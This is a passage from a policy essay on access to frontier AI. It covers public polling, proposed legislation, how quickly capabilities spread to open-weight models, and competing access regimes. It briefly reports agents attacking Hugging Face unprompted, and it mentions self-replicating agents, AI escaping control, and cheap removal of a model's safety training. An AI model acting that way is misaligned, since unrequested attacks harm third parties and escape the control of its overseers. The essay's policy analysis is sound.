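Polls show that most Americans want the government involved, but that many don't expect it to do the job well. Americans also disagree about who should be in charge.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters on who should oversee AI. Of those surveyed, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The top three were nearly level, given the margin of error of 3 percentage points.

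The industry came first even though few people trust it on safety. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports another December 2025 poll, of 2,257 likely voters, in which only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Demand Progress, the group behind the poll, campaigns for AI regulation. Both results can be right, because someone might distrust companies and still think they understand the technology better than Congress does. The choices Fox News reports also didn't include an independent regulator.

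CBS News found more agreement when people could assign responsibility to more than one party. Its September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults found that Americans wanted companies and the government to manage AI together, and tended to doubt that companies would do so responsibly on their own (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). But in May, two-thirds of 2,064 adults said that US policy certainly or probably wouldn't ensure that people use AI appropriately (CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026)).

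By October, about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

Many people distrusted the companies before Mythos. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours caution. In that poll, 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 56% of voters supported a federal agency while 14% didn't (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)).

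These results are evidence against treating any one decision-maker as the public's choice, including the president, whose administration has had a large say in practice. But they don't show whom people would trust to choose the first users of a dangerous model, which is a narrower question than who should oversee AI.

### What new laws would change

The bills in Congress would resolve some of De Mooy's questions. She describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. The bill uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so developers could predict whether they would be covered. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. That would help Congress notice a problem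 but wouldn't establish who may use a model.

The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models could have a larger effect. Whether it would make decisions fairer depends mostly on whether officials must give reasons and meet deadlines. Without those requirements, the power to block models would give the current practice a firmer legal basis but would not fix it.

Anthropic's own proposal would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Quartz (2026). That is a tenth of the threshold in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that officials could block a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. An agency would review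 which developers the law covers at least once a year. Anthropic also wants procedural and judicial safeguards to keep that agency from having too much discretion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law could reach models a lab uses internally and never releases. It would also be harder to avoid by keeping one training run just below a threshold. But officials would still need some way to decide whether a particular model is safe to sell, so this approach can't replace testing.

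All of these proposals would probably leave open De Mooy's question about who gets access, because they mainly concern whether a model is safe enough to release. Congress could address that question separately by requiring whoever chooses the first users, whether a lab or an agency, to publish the criteria and give rejected applicants a reason and a chance to appeal. Officials wouldn't have to reveal any of their tests.

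## How should expectations change as models grow more powerful?

A law that Congress passes in 2027 may still be in force when models can do far more than today's. By then, people without access to the best model will be at a greater disadvantage, and a mistaken release will do more harm.

Suppose a small engineering firm can't use the best model. If the model saves each engineer an hour a week, the firm loses little. If the model can do three weeks of design work in an afternoon, the firm may lose most of its contracts to a competitor that has it. But the same progress could turn a tool that helps a criminal write convincing emails into one that attacks a hundred hospitals without his supervision.

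When a lab decides whether to withhold an ability, it should weigh the harm that release would add against the benefit that users would lose. Greater capability raises both. If both become ten times as large, the lab should make the same choice as before, but the wrong choice would do ten times as much damage, so accurate testing becomes more valuable.

In 2017, when most leading developers still published much of their research, Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that more openness about code and research would probably benefit society in the short and medium term. In the longer term, he thought, openness could stop a small group from monopolising AI's benefits, but it could also bring competitors so close together that a lab couldn't take time for safety without losing the race.

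Bostrom added that the answer may depend on whether we aim to benefit people alive now or all future generations. A patient with five years to live has a reason to want fast progress that doesn't apply to someone born in 2100. He thought openness about safety methods and goals looked good on either view, so a lab could owe the public that kind of openness even while it withholds a model.

### How soon a withheld ability appears elsewhere

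A lab can keep an ability off the market, but it can't stop other developers from building the same thing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple formula. If a developer spends *i* dollars on computing, its model's performance is

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

where *f*<sub>h</sub> converts dollars into computing operations and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same money buys more performance every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to 93% accuracy on a standard image recognition test. By 2021 it cost $5.

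Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of more efficient AI training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that each developer can do more with the same budget, so those with the most money usually stay ahead. The models available to the public can therefore get much better every year without getting any closer to the best one.

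The access effect can be fast. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months. If both rates applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, an equally good one would cost about $28 million after one year, $2 million after three and $175,000 after five. The rates may differ for language models, but the cost of training one to a given level is also falling.

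Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long this takes. Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed ones for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and found that open models were four months behind on average. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled the test scores and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to score higher would lengthen the lag to six months. The true gap may also be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests and because labs don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by task. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight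 models*.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and got about as far on AISI's simulated networks as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A full attempt at one of these networks, The Last Ones, cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with either Claude model.

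AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance. Even so, its results are a reason to temper the excitement around GLM-5.2, which Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described as matching the newer Opus 4.8 at working independently.

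If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open model that could hack as well as April's Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned that its results don't predict this, because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps it had seen. But a lab that withholds an ability should plan for attackers to have something similar within a year.

### The time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the limited time when we know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but they can't yet do it.

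She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A government that wants to follow the most advanced systems has a frontier target, and it can concentrate on the few companies that own enormous computing clusters. A government that wants to stop novices from making smallpox has a fixed-capability target. The capability stays the same while the cost of getting it falls, so officials have to watch more people every year.

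Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium each year, until officials have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that real nuclear controls have been more manageable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Even those controls required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

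So Toner would use the buffer to prepare rather than try to restrict access forever. Governments could train the operators of power stations and water systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends preparing society, because limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and it also blocks good uses.

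How long the buffer needs to be depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software of a bank and a hospital group. The bank needs three months to repair its systems and the hospitals need twelve (these times are invented). Both start repairs when the model appears, and attackers get an open equivalent four to seven months later, the range AISI gives.

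With a four-month lag, the bank finishes a month early, but attackers have eight months to exploit the hospitals' remaining flaws, or five months if the lag is seven. If testers had predicted the ability and the hospitals had started six months before the model appeared, attackers would have two months with the shorter lag and none with the longer. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide availability for a while and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

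Withholding a capability from the public is most useful until defenders finish their repairs or attackers get an equivalent, whichever comes first. After that, the restriction mostly affects people who follow the rules. It may still do some good, since an open model available to attackers could be worse at some tasks, but the lab should have to justify the restriction again.

The buffer fails if new dangers arrive faster than people can deal with them. If a new model reveals another set of flaws every four months, and a team needs six months to fix each set, the team will fix only four of the six sets found in two years. Some software maintainers already had more reports from Project Glasswing than they could handle.

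Toner admits that her approach might not prevent a catastrophe if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. She also limits it to misuse by people, and is less optimistic about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Some misuse may also be hard to adapt to. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

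### General release, with exceptions that expire

One possible rule would keep general release as the default and give every exception an end date. A lab that blocked exploit writing, for example, would have to say when the block would end, and could renew it only by publishing new evidence that the danger remained. This would put the burden of proof on the lab, which has the test results, and would prevent a temporary block from becoming permanent because nobody reconsidered it.

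An exception could also serve a limited purpose. *Staged release* tentatively suggests launching closed frontier models without fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and using a narrow release to find and fix problems. Such an exception would end once the lab had fixed them.

The lab has to choose an end date before anyone knows how the repairs will go. A six-month block would end long before the hospital group had finished its repairs. For an ability such as pathogen design, there may be no repair to wait for. As with a head start, the lab could instead end the block once repairs have progressed far enough, or once an open model reaches the same score. Someone outside the lab would have to decide when that had happened, because otherwise the lab could keep the block in place.

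This rule would look too permissive if attacks rose sharply whenever a block expired, even though open models already had the blocked ability. It would also look worse if open models' lag grew from months to years, because a lab could then keep an ability from attackers long enough to justify a long restriction.

### Access that narrows as capability rises

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three permanent tiers. Tier 1 systems are for learning and have deliberately limited abilities. Anyone can use them anonymously or download the weights. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, and registration and monitoring increase with capability. Tier 3 systems are at or near the frontier, and only vetted organisations can use them, for approved purposes and with full records.

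An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of errors in its field (*D*), and its intended use and safety record (*S*). The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

*T* = max(*T<sub>C</sub>*, *T<sub>A</sub>*, *T<sub>D</sub>*, *T<sub>S</sub>*)

An agent with Tier 2 skills that can acquire resources and start copies of itself would probably be in Tier 3. A developer couldn't lower a frontier model's tier by selling it as a school tutor.

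This rule is attractive because a student can get help without paperwork, while anyone who uses the most dangerous abilities is identifiable. Toh and Jain also give a good reason to keep the strongest weights private. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing. Tests on an original model therefore reveal little about altered copies.

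Read literally, though, the proposal would take away access that people already have. Fable 5 was near the frontier when Anthropic released it to the public, so it would probably have been in Tier 3. A freelance programmer who only had to pay for it in July 2026 would have needed the backing of an approved organisation.

Defining Tier 3 by the frontier also creates a problem that Toner's distinction makes clear. A model that can help design a pathogen in 2027 may be far behind the frontier by 2029, but the pathogen will be just as dangerous. Toh and Jain partly avoid this by giving most weight to tests of dangerous abilities when separating Tier 2 from Tier 3.

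They concede that their system concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. If open models kept matching Tier 3 systems within a few months, the paperwork would burden honest users and hardly slow anyone else. Frequent misuse by vetted organisations would also count against the proposal, because the vetting justifies excluding everyone else.

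### Public control of the strongest systems

A government could instead own the strongest systems, or several governments could share them through a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The United States did something similar with nuclear technology in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave a civilian commission control of the country's nuclear materials and the plants that made them. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence.

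The case for public control gets stronger as models improve. A company may have a fair claim to run a coding assistant as it likes, but it has little claim to do the same with a system that could defeat an army. A public owner also wouldn't need to make money from the system, and could offer its benefits as services, such as medical diagnosis in public hospitals.

Many people would fear the owner of the strongest AI more than the AI itself. One danger raised in the debate about concentrated power is a state that has both an army and exclusive use of that AI. Sharing control among several countries would reduce this danger, but it would also slow decisions, and any member might secretly build its own system.

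Toner's distinction also clarifies what public control could achieve. Few computing clusters are large enough to train a frontier model, so a government could plausibly control them. Five years later, many companies could afford to train an equivalent model, and the government would struggle to keep the same ability out of private hands. If equivalents appeared within months, the state would control little that others didn't have, which would be a reason to reject the rule. Evidence that officials had used their exclusive access against critics or political opponents would be a more serious reason.

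### Slower development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He doesn't want to halt training. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their models safer.

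Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could make progress even faster. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, stronger agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

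His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so they can check how it trains and tests its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

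Slower development could help people outside the labs without leaving them further behind, because the labs' own staff would also have to wait for more capable models. If a dangerous ability arrived a year later, the hospital group could finish its repairs first, provided it knew what to prepare for.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would widen the gap in access to AI capabilities between the labs and everyone else.

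Slowing down also delays the benefits. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slowdown would put some patients in the same position.

Rivals are also a problem, as Bostrom anticipated. A lab that is four months ahead and pauses alone for a year will probably lose its lead. Its followers might slow down too if they learn from its models' outputs, but the lab can't count on that. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also wants restrictions on advanced chips and better protection against model theft.

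Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a slowdown. According to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused one, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken.

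This rule becomes less effective over time, since a joint pause works only while few developers can build the models in question. Pilz and colleagues point out that the access effect keeps increasing the number who can. If a slower year produced no better safeguards, or less careful developers used it to catch up, that would be strong evidence against pacing. Embedded evaluators could at least report what the labs had done with the time.

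### The strongest system for everyone

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to pursue their own aims, and contrasted this with using AI centrally to automate all valuable work. A month earlier, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence should become cheap and widely available, and that no person, company or country should have too much of it.

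The best argument for giving everybody the strongest system is that nobody could then use exclusive access to dominate the rest. People also know their own needs better than a committee does, so they would find uses that no committee would think of.

Amodei raised the main objection in January 2026, when he worried about a world full of people with a "superintelligent genius in their pocket" (SiliconANGLE (2026)). If a billion people had such a system and one in ten million wanted to kill as many strangers as possible, there would be 100 such people. Other users' systems might protect them against fraud or hacking, but a single engineered pathogen could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine.

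Zuckerberg said Meta would have to be careful about which models it published openly, and Altman wanted researchers first to solve the problem of making AI do what people want. Their actual position may therefore be closer to general release with exceptions than to their slogans.

Equal access to models wouldn't make people equally powerful. A person who can afford to run one copy of a model is still much weaker than a company that runs 100,000. The price of computing would therefore matter as much as access to the model.

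A mass-casualty attack that depended on help from a public model, and that no older tool could have supported, would be evidence against this rule. Trials showing that AI helps beginners a lot in the laboratory would be a better warning, because they could come before anyone was hurt. The 2025 virology trial found no significant gain on its main measure, but it tested much weaker models.

### What people could expect at three levels

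The rules lead to different expectations as models improve. The table compares these expectations for today's models, models that reliably do weeks of expert work, and models that exceed experts in most fields.

| Rule | Today's models | Weeks of expert work | Better than most experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, with exceptions that expire | The best model, with a few abilities blocked until a stated date | Most abilities within months, with longer blocks where repairs are slow | More blocks, each with a published reason and a review date |
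| Access by tier | Open access to basic models, and better ones after registration | Older models after registration, and the best only through an approved organisation | Mostly results, such as medicines, from approved organisations |
| Public control of the strongest systems | Little change | Commercial models below a legal limit, and public services that use stronger ones | Public services and a vote on who runs the system, but no direct use |
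| Slower development | The same models, with a longer wait for new ones | Access after outside evaluators have checked the safeguards | No such model until developers can show that they control it |
| The strongest system for everyone | The best model, as far as price and computing allow | The same expert help that large companies have | A system as strong as anyone else's, and the risk from everyone else's |

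For today's models, most of the rules would leave an ordinary user with roughly the access she has now. The main exception is access tiers, which could require her to go through an approved organisation. The evidence so far doesn't justify that requirement for coding or writing help. She can reasonably expect a strong general model, and an explanation and a review date for anything the lab blocks.

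Whether people are competing will matter even more once models can do weeks of expert work. Pilz and colleagues note that extra performance is worth little once a model is good enough for the job, as with software that reads handwritten digits. But in trading or bidding for contracts, even a small lead can decide who wins. In those fields, a small firm could reasonably expect the same terms as its larger competitors, and only a short delay if some of them get access first.

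If models exceed experts in most fields, it would be hard for labs to safely keep an unconditional promise to let the public use them directly. People would have more reason to insist on other things from labs and governments, such as medicines, a share of the income, protection against misuse and a say in who controls the system. Developers should also tell the public about a dangerous ability as soon as they can forecast it, because hospitals and water companies can't use the adaptation buffer if they don't know it has begun.

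A lab might be tempted to call its model too powerful for the public just when keeping the model for itself became most profitable. It could reduce suspicion of this motive by publishing in advance which test results would lead it to narrow access and which would lead it to widen access again.
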